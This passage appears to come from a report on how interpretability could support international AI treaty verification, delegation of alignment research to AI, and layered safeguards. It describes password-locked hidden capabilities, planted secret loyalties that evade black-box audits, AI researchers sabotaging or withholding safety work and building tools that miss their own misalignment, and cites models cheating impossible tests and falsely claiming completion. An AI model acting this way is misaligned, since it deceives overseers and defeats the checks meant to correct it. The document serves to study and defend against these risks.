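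A chip count lets inspectors check a limit on training with simple arithmetic. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or three times the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. If the operator can show that 9,500 of the chips were busy with permitted work, the other 500 could have performed at most 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to break a limit of 10²⁵.

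Inspectors have no comparable calculation for a model's aims. Scher and Thiergart estimate that agreements on how models behave, such as a promise that no model will carry out a military first strike, are "1–100? years" away. The range is wide because nobody can say how long it will take to give advanced AI the right values. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check that a state had used the agreed rules, but current tests can't establish what the finished model is inclined to do. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, calls for independent checks on how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety testing was done properly, but its list doesn't include the model's aims. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the longest of these studies, explicitly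 leaves interpretability out of scope.

### What reliable reading could add

A treaty could forbid states from training models for a particular purpose, such as attacking power grids. Today inspectors would have to test for the ability, and Harack and colleagues describe how a state could hide it by training the model to show it only after receiving a secret password. The model would then look ordinary in every test. Evaluators can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the model a little further, but if the ability is locked well enough, they may find no trace of it to strengthen. Inspectors with good interpretability tools might find the knowledge directly. They would still have to decide what it was for, since a model that defends power grids also needs to understand how people attack them.

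Governments might also want to run one AI system together, perhaps to watch for AI emergencies. Each would want proof that the system doesn't favour another member, so a scan that finds nothing would have to reassure every partner. Inspectors would have an unusual advantage because the partners could agree on the data and code beforehand and watch the training, so no government would have sole access to the model while it was being made. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool resources, whereas verifying rules for computations in each other's data centres could first need up to five years of serious work. A shared system is therefore a sensible place to try using interpretability in a treaty.

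A third use is to find secret loyalties, which are aims that favour a particular actor and become active only under conditions chosen by whoever planted them. A model that advises on government contracts might assess bids fairly unless one contains a certain phrase, and then favour that bidder. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such loyalties can escape auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs. In the same work, some ordinary models also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, so leading questions can make a model appear to have a secret loyalty when it has none.

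Reading a model's internals wouldn't automatically reveal secret loyalties. The probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for sleeper agents could tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, but only when someone supplied the trigger. Such a probe would be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing it beforehand. A treaty on secret loyalties might therefore need continuous monitoring as well as inspections, which governments would find harder to accept.

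### Showing that the inspected model is the one in use

Treaty inspectors can't count on the people who trained a model to cooperate, or on the developer to accept the findings, as a company's auditors usually can. They therefore have to begin by confirming that they have the right model.

Inspectors could use a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the string, but nobody can recover the weights from it. The state hands over the string early on, and inspectors recompute it when they receive the model to check that it matches. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing strings from training, testing and use, and repeating parts of the training run to check that it produces the declared weights.

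Matching strings show that the state possesses the inspected model, but the state may be using a different one. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a prototype that works on its live systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks there are several ways to get the same assurance.

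Anthropic built the prototype to guard against sophisticated attackers who might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. Under a treaty, the suspect would be the model's owner. Anthropic can trust its own signatures, but a foreign government would need to know that nobody at the company had signed the output of some other model. The prototype is good evidence that the check can run on a commercial service, but governments would still need to find hardware that both sides trust to run it.

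If inspectors can't check every output, they can rerun a random sample in a data centre that both sides trust. When a share *f* of outputs comes from a substitute model, a sample of *n* contains none of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of outputs come from the substitute, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a million does, inspectors need about three million samples for the same chance. So sampling would expose a state that had replaced the model entirely, but probably not one that used a different model for a few important military decisions.

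The commitment must also cover the code that runs the model, because steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. Developers also often change a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of changes that would let inspectors limit how far the released model departs from the tested one, but nobody knows what limit would be safe for interpretability. A little training on bad examples can make a model misbehave widely, so a cautious treaty would require a new inspection after any change to the weights.

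### Giving access without giving away the weights

No government will let a rival copy its best model. The most developed way to check a model without copying it is confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips. Each side encrypts its data so that only an agreed program on particular hardware can decrypt it. The chip runs the program and signs the result, and neither side sees the other's data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations.

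Harack thinks this approach is ready for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand a country like the United States or China. For those cases, he and his colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The inspected state would bring its model there, and the commitment would show that it had brought the right one.

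Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can learn little if the program reports only a pass or a fail. A thousand such answers take up 125 bytes, while a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte. So the answers couldn't be used to smuggle out the model, but a single answer might still be valuable. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, where the result could expose a weakness in a country's defences.

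Interpretability makes the access problem worse. As one safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest letting inspectors run the model without letting them freely examine its individual weights. But interpretability tools have to record a great deal of the model's internal activity, and some also need the weights. Inspectors would have to build any tools specific to the model, such as sparse autoencoders, inside the neutral data centre and leave the recordings and finished tools there.

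Scher and Thiergart think human inspectors may be the simpler choice for tests that need this much access. But inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can check that a program keeps nothing it shouldn't. They also suggest an "evaluations bot", an AI that the two governments build together and trust to examine the model on its own. That would suit interpretability well, since a good investigation involves following up unexpected leads. To trust the bot, though, the governments would first have to solve the problem they built it for, which is how to be sure of an AI's aims.

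### Agreeing on the tools

The inspected state will want to see the inspectors' tools, in case they are designed to steal its secrets. The inspectors will want to hide them, because a state that knows the tests can train its models to pass. Harack adds that some tests contain dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons.

Requiring the state to commit to its weights before it sees the tools can ease this conflict, because the state can then examine the tools' code without being able to change the model. The state could also keep the right to refuse a test, as Harack and colleagues suggest, although refusing a reasonable one would make other governments suspicious. The commitment works only once for each tool, because the state can train its next model against anything it has seen. Inspectors would therefore need a steady supply of new methods that still work on models trained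 against the old ones.

Either side might also rig a tool. Harack and colleagues list several defences:

- Experts from neutral countries could examine the private code.
- Several governments could build tools for the same purpose and compare the results.
- Inspectors could exchange part of a private tool for a public equivalent and see whether it still does what its makers declared.

Interpretability offers another defence, because the parties can try the tools on test models. Each government would contribute some clean models and some with planted loyalties, without telling the other which was which. A tool built to produce false accusations would flag too many clean models, and one built to protect a guilty state would miss too many planted loyalties. The parties should include the model being inspected in the same batch, unlabelled, in case someone has designed a tool to work correctly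 only during trials.

### Reading a model that someone has prepared

A company's miss rate is an average over various planted flaws, but a cheating state would look for the most effective method of concealment and use only that.

Suppose inspectors test their tools on 60 models, ten for each of six concealment methods. The tools find every loyalty hidden by five of the methods but miss eight of the ten hidden by the sixth. The average miss rate is 13%, but a state that discovers the sixth method will escape detection about 80% of the time. Treaty tools should therefore be tested by having skilled engineers with plenty of computing power try to hide a forbidden aim, and inspectors should plan for the method that escapes detection most often. Even then, a state may have discovered a method that the engineers didn't.

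Inspectors can make concealment harder by examining more than the finished model. If they can read versions saved throughout training, the state has to hide the aim in all of them or forge a convincing history. Harack and colleagues also suggest checking the training code and data for signs of a password lock. Inspectors could use the state's algorithm to train small models on data known to be clean, then estimate how capable the full model should be. A model that performs much worse than expected may have hidden capabilities. Harack and colleagues aren't sure that even skilled people with full access would catch a well-made lock without a lot of time for such experiments.

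Interpretability tools that can't clear a model could still deter cheating. A government that sees a 50% chance of being caught may decide that building a secret loyalty into a model isn't worth risking sanctions or the loss of access to a shared system. This depends on how much the government stands to gain, and it might accept the risk for a decisive military advantage.

### Settling disputes

A government needs stronger evidence to accuse another of cheating than a company needs to discard one of its own models, which it can do on a hunch. The accuser has to convince its allies, and preferably some neutral countries, while the accused tries to cast doubt on the finding.

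A reading of a model's internals would be easy to dispute on its own. The accuser might say a feature represents loyalty to the other government, while the accused might say it represents ordinary knowledge about that government. Inspectors should therefore confirm the finding as auditors do, by changing the feature and then producing the forbidden behaviour in the unaltered model. Experts from a third country could repeat the demonstration in the neutral data centre. Reporting only the word "fail" protects secrets best, but it doesn't give outsiders enough to judge the finding, so the parties need to agree beforehand how much more each may see after a failed test.

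False alarms would also be common. If the tools wrongly flag 5% of compliant models and two states inspect 24 such models a year between them, there is a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of at least one false accusation each year. If violations are rare, most alarms will be false. A first alarm should therefore lead only to more tests. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of a data centre or partial penalties.

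Proving that a model has a planted loyalty doesn't establish who planted it. An employee or a foreign hacker could have done it without the government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues would require companies and governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that reported a violation would look less guilty than one that kept quiet.

The obvious precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers each of the agency's methods for use with AI. The agency inspects nuclear programmes but leaves punishment to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. The same division would be useful for AI, because inspectors could report that a reading was uncertain without having to decide on sanctions.

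### The openings in 2026

No government has agreed to anything like this. The closest diplomatic opening is between the United States and China. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel would help the governments warn each other, but it wouldn't require either to open a model to the other. The talks would be a good place to discuss smaller steps, such as a shared format for commitments or a joint trial on a model that neither side considers secret.

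Later that month, six American technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A foreign government would have little reason to trust auditors who answer to American companies, but the auditors could still practice reading models they didn't build and reporting findings without revealing trade secrets.

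Anthropic has gone further by committing to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support these evaluators, covering who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. To be useful for treaties, the proposal would have to include access to the model's weights and saved versions, and a right to publish findings that the company disputes. Anthropic has also promised either a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or an explanation of why it decided against one.

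### The hardware checks that would remain

Interpretability can only help with models that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that a state has to prove, and a cheating state will fake whichever is easiest. The figures here are invented, but they illustrate what happens when inspectors improve their checks on only one of the four claims.

| How the state cheats | Chance of being caught today | With good interpretability | With good interpretability, but no tracking of chips |
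|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about how it made or used a declared model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Declares a model that secretly breaks the rules | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Does undeclared work in a declared data centre | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Trains a model in a hidden data centre | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of being caught if it chooses the safest method | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Better interpretability tools raise the chance of catching a careful cheat from 20% to 60%. Further progress in interpretability doesn't raise it any more, because the cheat has moved to a hidden data centre. If governments stop tracking chips because they have the new tools, the chance falls to 10%, lower than before they had them.

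Governments would still have to track chips from the factory onwards, look for hidden data centres and account for how declared ones use their computing time. They would also need new hardware to prove which model is running and to keep the inspection secure. Baker and colleagues' work on sensors, network monitors and protected chips would become more important, because interpretability results are useless if they come from the wrong model.

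Governments could relax the limit on the size of training runs, but only where size serves as a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart use it as a proxy because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for a treaty to rely on directly. If interpretability tools were good enough for clearance, a treaty could allow a large run on condition that inspectors examine the model with them during training and before deployment. Inspectors would still count chips, but mainly to check that the list of models was complete.

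Some limits would have to stay even then. A model that faithfully serves its own government is aligned from that government's point of view, but it may terrify a rival. If a limit is meant to stop either side from gaining a decisive military advantage, learning that the other side's model is loyal and obedient is no reason to lift the limit.

Governments also can't wait for interpretability before they build the hardware. Harack and colleagues estimate that monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, but new features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. If that number halved every year, a project that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 300 in five years, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller data centres.

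## Handing safety research to AI systems

Many AI developers expect their own systems to do most of the research that will make later systems safe, because they doubt people can finish it in time. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable systems, and in the other, they help people handle such systems safely. Carlsmith expects a disaster if the first loop speeds up while the second still depends on a few human researchers, unless the remaining safety work turns out to be small.

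He wants developers to aim first for an AI that can safely do all the thinking for alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build this AI first and then use its help. People could continue to supervise such a system, so they could delegate research without giving up control of it.

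*The Checklist* (2024), a personal view by the head of one of Anthropic's safety research groups, calls the stage in which developers hand safety research to AI systems "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". It argues that if developers have adequate safeguards when superhuman systems arrive, it will probably be because AI sped up safety research beforehand. Its author also hoped that interpretability would provide some of the strongest evidence that a system is safe.

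The plan's weak point is that a misaligned AI could produce research that only looks sound. If asked to design a test for deception, it could design one that misses the kind of deception its successor will use. It could also hold back its best ideas, which would be harder to notice because the work it handed in would be correct.

Research that makes AI more capable has the same problem in a milder form. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement for alignment. They can also repeat a failed training run, but may not get a second chance if they trust a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

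### Where automation stands

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

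In the same month, Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that estimate.

Both announcements concern AI research in general. Some of the progress should carry over to alignment research, because it also involves a great deal of ordinary programming, computing and data collection, as *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* notes. Whether safety work keeps pace then depends partly on how much of the new labour that companies gain is assigned to it.

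The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage of automation in which agents write test environments, monitor other models and try to improve scores on human-defined alignment measures, while people choose the research directions and interpret the evidence. The paper also gives examples of unreliable work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these figures are weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary work. But researchers often attempt things that turn out to be impossible, and a supervisor needs an AI assistant to admit when it can't complete a task.

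### Judging the work and judging the researcher

A supervisor can judge research by examining the result or whoever produced it, and most people do both. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

In another of his examples, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that a programmer has deliberately hidden. If the manager has good evidence that the programmer isn't hiding anything, the ordinary review is enough. Similarly, developers who could reliably read an AI researcher's goals from its internals would no longer need a kind of review that few scientific fields have ever had, one that can withstand deliberate sabotage.

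How much this helps depends on the type of research. Carlsmith distinguishes work that improves a number, work that resembles normal experimental science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

| Type of research | Example | How well people can check it | What a reading of the researcher's goals adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Making a model cheat less often on tests | Well, if the number measures the right thing | Evidence that the researcher didn't exploit a flaw in the measure |
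| Experimental science | Finding out which kinds of training make a model fake good behaviour | Fairly well, by repeating and extending the experiments | Evidence that the researcher didn't hide inconvenient results |
| Conceptual work | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe | Poorly, because experts often disagree | Evidence of an honest effort, but not that the argument is right |

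Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the experimental work. Alignment researchers can run experiments at computer speed and have far better access to a model than neuroscientists have to a brain. He would then use large amounts of this automated labour to improve methods for checking conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. If they can, the same method of supervision might help people get reliable answers to alignment questions they can't judge directly.

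### What reading and writing goals would add

The central difficulty in Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* is that a developer can't safely test the behaviour that matters most, which is whether an AI would decline a real chance to take over. The developer has to infer this from the AI's behaviour in safe situations, and the inference has to be right the first time.

He divides the problem into four steps:

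1. Get the AI to follow instructions in situations that are safe to test.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Make sure that it will still follow instructions when it has dangerous options.
4. Give it instructions that rule out harmful behaviour.

Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest, because an AI that is good at faking behaves just like one that isn't faking. Reading the AI's goals would help most with this step. It would also help with the third, since someone who knows an AI's goals can better predict what it will do in a new situation. If developers could also change what the AI believes about its surroundings, they might convince it that it had a real opportunity to take over, then watch what it did. At present, a capable AI may recognise that such an opportunity is fake.

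Writing goals directly into an AI system, as in retargeting, would go further than reading them, but delegation doesn't require it because developers can refuse to use a misaligned AI researcher. Reading only the system's beliefs and plans would also be useful. A saboteur has to predict what reviewers will notice, and an auditor might find those predictions even if the goal behind them remained hidden.

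The auditor also doesn't need to show that the AI thinks or feels like a person. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. When deciding whether to delegate research to a system, the auditor can therefore focus on the narrower question of whether it will do the research as instructed, even when it could get away with doing something else.

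### Delegating in stages

With reliable reading, developers could delegate research in a repeating cycle:

1. Audit the AI researcher for hidden goals, and for signs that it is holding back.
2. Assign it work, starting with experiments that people can check.
3. Check the results in proportion to the doubt that remains about the researcher and the harm that a wrong result could do.
4. Let it help to build its successor, while people keep control of the test models and the standard for passing.
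5. Audit the successor before giving it any work, using tools that the old researcher could not alter.

The third step lets developers compensate for a weak audit by checking the researcher's work more thoroughly. Suppose a researcher has a 4.5% chance of being misaligned after its audit, and reviewers catch 90% of sabotage. The chance that it is misaligned and its sabotage gets through is 0.45%. This is lower than the risk from a researcher with a 0.58% chance of being misaligned whose work is not checked. For conceptual work, where reviewers might catch only 10% of sabotage, the risk from the first researcher would be about 4%. Developers should therefore give conceptual work only to the researchers they have the most reason to trust.

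Checks on finished work can't reveal good ideas that an AI researcher has withheld, because withholding them leaves no error for a reviewer to catch. An auditor would need to find, for instance, that the AI had represented a better method internally while writing up a worse one. Interpretability would therefore be valuable even if it could only detect such withholding.

For the last two steps, Carlsmith recommends that developers increase an AI's abilities while it is still confined to safe situations, then test the stronger version thoroughly before giving it dangerous options. New abilities may change how an AI thinks in ways that are hard to predict, and introducing them at the same time as dangerous options would make any failure more likely and more serious.

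### How the risk builds up

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain in which Agent 0 helps provide the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The evidence for each agent has to show whether it is scheming and whether people will be able to assess its research well enough to judge the next agent. Carlsmith finds the chain encouraging because each generation only has to get the next one right, rather than solve the whole problem of controlling a superintelligence.

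But a small risk at each step adds up. If the chance that an audited model is misaligned is *r*, and the audits' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* generations is misaligned is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

In the earlier example of a 10% prior and 95% detection, a clean scan leaves a risk *r* of 0.58%, and the cumulative risk over ten generations is about 6%. With 60% detection, *r* rises to 4.5% and the cumulative risk to about 37%.

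| Assumption | Risk in each generation | Chance that at least one of ten is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Tools always detect 95% of misaligned models | 0.58% | 6% |
| Tools always detect 60% | 4.5% | 37% |
| Tools detect 95% for five generations, then 60% | 0.58%, then 4.5% | 23% |
| Tools always detect 95%, and the prior falls from 10% to 1% after the first generation | 0.58%, then 0.05% | 1% |

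The third row shows what could happen if Chris Olah is right that models become harder to read as they surpass human ability. The fourth shows the optimistic case, in which each aligned AI researcher makes its successor much less likely to be misaligned. The choice between these assumptions matters more than the exact miss rate of today's tools, and nobody has measured either.

The 6% figure can describe two different situations. If a misaligned generation has no influence on later audits, the tenth model has a 0.58% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned third generation would be dangerous while it was in use, but the next audit could end the problem. If a misaligned generation always passes on its goals and helps to hide them, the tenth model has the full 6% chance, nearly ten times as high. Keeping the audits independent of the AI systems doing the research could therefore reduce the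 final risk almost as much as cutting the risk at each step tenfold.

If the prior is no lower, keeping the total risk over ten generations to 1% would require a risk of about 0.1% at each step. In the earlier calculation, demonstrating that level took about 350 test models with no misses. Developers would need a new set of test models for every generation, since each new model may be harder to audit than the last.

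### Honest researchers can be wrong

Even a perfect reading of an AI's goals would not prove that its research is correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage, handing safety research to AI systems could lead developers to release a misaligned model while very confident that it is safe. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a much more capable one.

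Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes on these tasks could be harder to catch than a person's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. Later research may depend on concepts that people can't understand, and reviewers may have to rush through large amounts of it.

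Interpretability could catch some of the errors in safety research done by AI systems. If a system's internal estimate of a model's safety was lower than the one it reported, interpretability tools might reveal that it was telling its supervisors what they wanted to hear. If the system sincerely believed a wrong conclusion, its estimate would match its report, and comparing them would not expose the error.

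The other problem is that many results may depend on the same mistake. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.01%. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the risk is about 2%. That is nearly 200 times as high, although no individual paper contains an error.

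That shared assumption could easily be an interpretability method. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of two papers that use the same technique, a dependence that is easy to spot, but agents that share weights and training data may have many others that nobody knows about. Good tools would also simplify the problem, because a few decisive readings are easier to combine into an assessment than hundreds of papers, but the whole assessment would then be only as reliable as those readings.

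To estimate how often such errors get through, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new experiments, chosen so that someone who knows only their results can predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then examine these few experiments carefully.

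### Letting AI researchers build the tools

In the scenarios discussed so far, interpretability matures before safety research is delegated to AI systems. But AI systems could also do the work that makes interpretability mature. Carlsmith thinks the field is especially suited to this because researchers can check its claims by experiment. He imagines large numbers of AI systems tracing circuits at a scale no human team could manage. Neel Nanda, who is otherwise sceptical about clearance, also allows that many highly capable AIs might get much further than people have.

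Having AI systems build interpretability tools is circular if developers need the finished tools before they can trust those systems. Developers can avoid this problem if they can verify that the tools work without trusting the AIs that built them. For example, they can plant flaws in models and measure how many of them an AI-built tool finds.

The comparison is unreliable if the tool's maker knows what the tests will contain. A scheming AI could build a tool that detects every kind of flaw researchers plant but misses the AI's own kind of misalignment. The tool's measured miss rate would be very low, yet it would still pass a model with that misalignment. Natural flaws are already difficult to represent in tests, and the AI would be deliberately exploiting that difficulty.

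To make it harder for AI systems to sabotage safety research, developers could begin with systems too limited to plan sabotage across many projects, and use unrelated models to build separate tools for the same purpose. People should make some of the test models themselves and keep them secret from these systems. Developers should prefer tools whose findings anyone can confirm by intervening on the model, because a tool that identifies a particular circuit is easier to check than one that only labels a model "aligned".

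These measures work better for positive findings than for clearance. People can confirm a deceptive plan that an AI-built tool finds, so it hardly matters who built the tool. But if the tool finds nothing, they have to trust that it would have found a plan if there were one. AI systems could therefore help interpretability reach the detection rung with little circularity, but using them to reach clearance requires either an independent check of what their tools miss or some other reason to trust the AIs.

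Carlsmith faces the same issue with his own goal. If building a trustworthy AI researcher requires a lot of conceptual help from AI, that help has to come from some other AI. He is cautiously optimistic that the kind of experimental work people already do will be enough to build the first one. He also allows that developers might get useful, checkable work from AIs that are scheming, but he considers this very dangerous and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If developers did try it, they should first aim to get enough research done to rule out scheming in the AIs they use next.

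### The slowdown plan in AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a more specific version of delegation. In its slowdown ending, developers first build Safer-1, a research AI that is misaligned but thinks in ordinary English. They keep its chain of thought free of hidden messages and euphemisms so they can catch it before it does serious harm. They then try different kinds of training and read the chain of thought to learn which of the intended goals the model has adopted.

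With that knowledge, they train Safer-2 on the same design and align it. The next model, Safer-3, is much smarter and uses a more advanced design that Safer-2 can read but people can't. Safer-2 therefore helps align Safer-3, and the developers repeat the process with each new generation.

This plan relies on the chain of thought for transparency, but that has become less dependable because recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Interpretability could replace it in the early steps. Developers could examine Safer-1's internals after each change in training to see which goals it had learned. Even a partial tool would be useful at this stage, because developers would be comparing many versions of one model to learn what training does, and not yet relying on any of them to be safe.

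The riskiest point comes when people can no longer read the new model, Safer-3, and have to trust Safer-2's account of it. If Safer-2 is misaligned or mistaken, they have no other way to check Safer-3. Interpretability tools that people had tested independently would give them one. These tools would be most valuable during this change of design, but that is also when tools built for the old design are most likely to fail.

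One of the scenario's authors has since defended this as a decent technical plan, possibly the best available. A critic replied that it works in the story only because the developers are extremely lucky, and that people would do far more good by gaining time and working on a plan that didn't depend on such luck. The author answered that he was comparing only technical plans and would also welcome more time. Carlsmith also thinks slowing development remains extremely important even if delegation works, because doing safety research in a rush while AI rapidly improves itself would be very dangerous.

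### Learning from a model without giving it tasks

Olah's "microscopes" are models that people would study but never allow to act or answer questions, so people would not need to trust research done by an AI. Nick Cammarata coined the term. As a small example from his own work, Olah has said that he learned a lot about the features that distinguish dog breeds by studying image models.

An AI that answers questions has to learn to give answers that people reward, so it might learn to manipulate those people. When a model is used as a microscope, people can decide which part of its knowledge to examine instead of relying on what it tells them, and they can test what they find. Olah also thinks that models trained only to predict pose a narrower range of risks than models trained with rewards to take actions.

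In alignment research, the natural model to study would be one trained to predict the results of alignment experiments. Bowkis and colleagues discuss such training as a way to make AI researchers better at judging evidence. Under Olah's approach, people would instead examine the model's internals to find out what it had learned about how training shapes goals, then test those conclusions with new experiments. The model wouldn't need to be cleared as trustworthy first, since false conclusions should fail the experiments. Conceptual conclusions that no experiment could test would still be hard to judge.

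However, the tools would have to extract complicated knowledge, such as what causes what, rather than just detect a few concepts. That may become very hard if a model's concepts are alien. Olah expected that people could understand the concepts of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, but only with effort. In a discussion of Olah's views, one participant also worried that even a model trained in isolation could leave something manipulative for the people studying it to find. Training it only on abstract games might reduce the danger, but such a model would contain no knowledge of diseases or other real problems.

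The main drawback of microscope AI is speed. Developers want to delegate research because human researchers are too slow, and with microscope AI people still have to read the model's internals. Developers could give that job to AI agents, but would then have to establish that the agents were accurately reporting what they found.

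## Which present safeguards could be dropped, and which could not

If developers could establish what an AI is trying to do, they would no longer have to treat every capable model as a possible saboteur, and some of their present safeguards would look wasteful. But most safeguards catch more than one kind of problem, and interpretability would deal with only some of those problems. Whether to drop a safeguard depends on what else it catches and how often it would catch a misaligned model that interpretability tools had missed.

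### When a second safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a developer has interpretability tools that miss 5% of misaligned models and a monitoring system that also misses 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.25% of misaligned models get past both (0.05 × 0.05). Dropping the monitoring would raise the miss rate to 5%, 20 times as high.

In practice, one cause may defeat both. A model that is unusually good at recognising tests, for instance, might mislead the tools and the monitors alike. Suppose a shared cause defeats both safeguards in 2% of cases, and so accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points in each miss rate. In the other 98% of cases, each safeguard has to miss about 3.06% to make up the remaining 3 points. The joint miss rate is then

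0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 2.1%

Dropping the monitoring would raise this from 2.1% to 5%, which is a little more than double.

Overlapping safeguards are still worth having. Out of every 100 misaligned models, monitoring catches 2.9 that the tools miss, compared with 4.75 if the two safeguards were independent. The overlap therefore reduces the number of additional models that monitoring catches by about two fifths, and increases the risk that gets past both safeguards eightfold. A developer who discovers an overlap like this should usually keep the existing safeguard and look for another that fails for different reasons.

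To compare the benefit with the cost, let *r* be the chance that a model is misaligned, *m* the miss rate of the tools alone, *j* the joint miss rate, and *H* the harm from a misaligned model that nobody detects. The second safeguard prevents an expected loss of

*r* × (*m* − *j*) × *H*

If *r* is 1% and *H* is $100 billion, the monitoring is worth $47.5 million when the safeguards are independent and $29 million when they share the cause described above. In both cases, it would be worth keeping if it cost $10 million but not if it cost $100 million. Someone who thinks the harm could include human extinction will set *H* far higher and keep almost every safeguard, so people who agree about how well the tools work may still disagree about which safeguards to keep.

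Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several redundant protections. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much it depends on those protections failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%, and a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be better.

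Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment methods across seven conditions that might make them fail, such as deception that emerges early in training or collusion between AIs. The cheapest methods, which train a model on feedback from people or other AIs, have almost all the same weaknesses. The one interpretability method, which finds and alters internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to early deception and to training that generalises badly, but not to the other five conditions. Debate between two AIs in front of a human judge has nearly the opposite weaknesses. The comparison rests on argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It also leaves out monitoring and testing.

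One recommendation is to give extra weight to methods that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often. Suppose interpretability tools miss 5% of cases, and the developer can keep only one other safeguard. Safeguard A also misses 5%, but in 4% of cases, it and the tools both fail for the same reason. Safeguard B misses 30%, independently of the tools. The tools and A together miss about 4% of cases, while the tools and B together miss 1.5%. A developer who drops the safeguard with the highest miss rate may therefore lose the most valuable one.

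### Restricting and monitoring AI agents

Restricting and monitoring agents guards against the possibility that they have aims nobody gave them, a doubt that only clearance could remove. But an agent with good aims can still delete the wrong files, obey a malicious user, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page. Companies limit what even their most trusted employees can access for much the same reasons.

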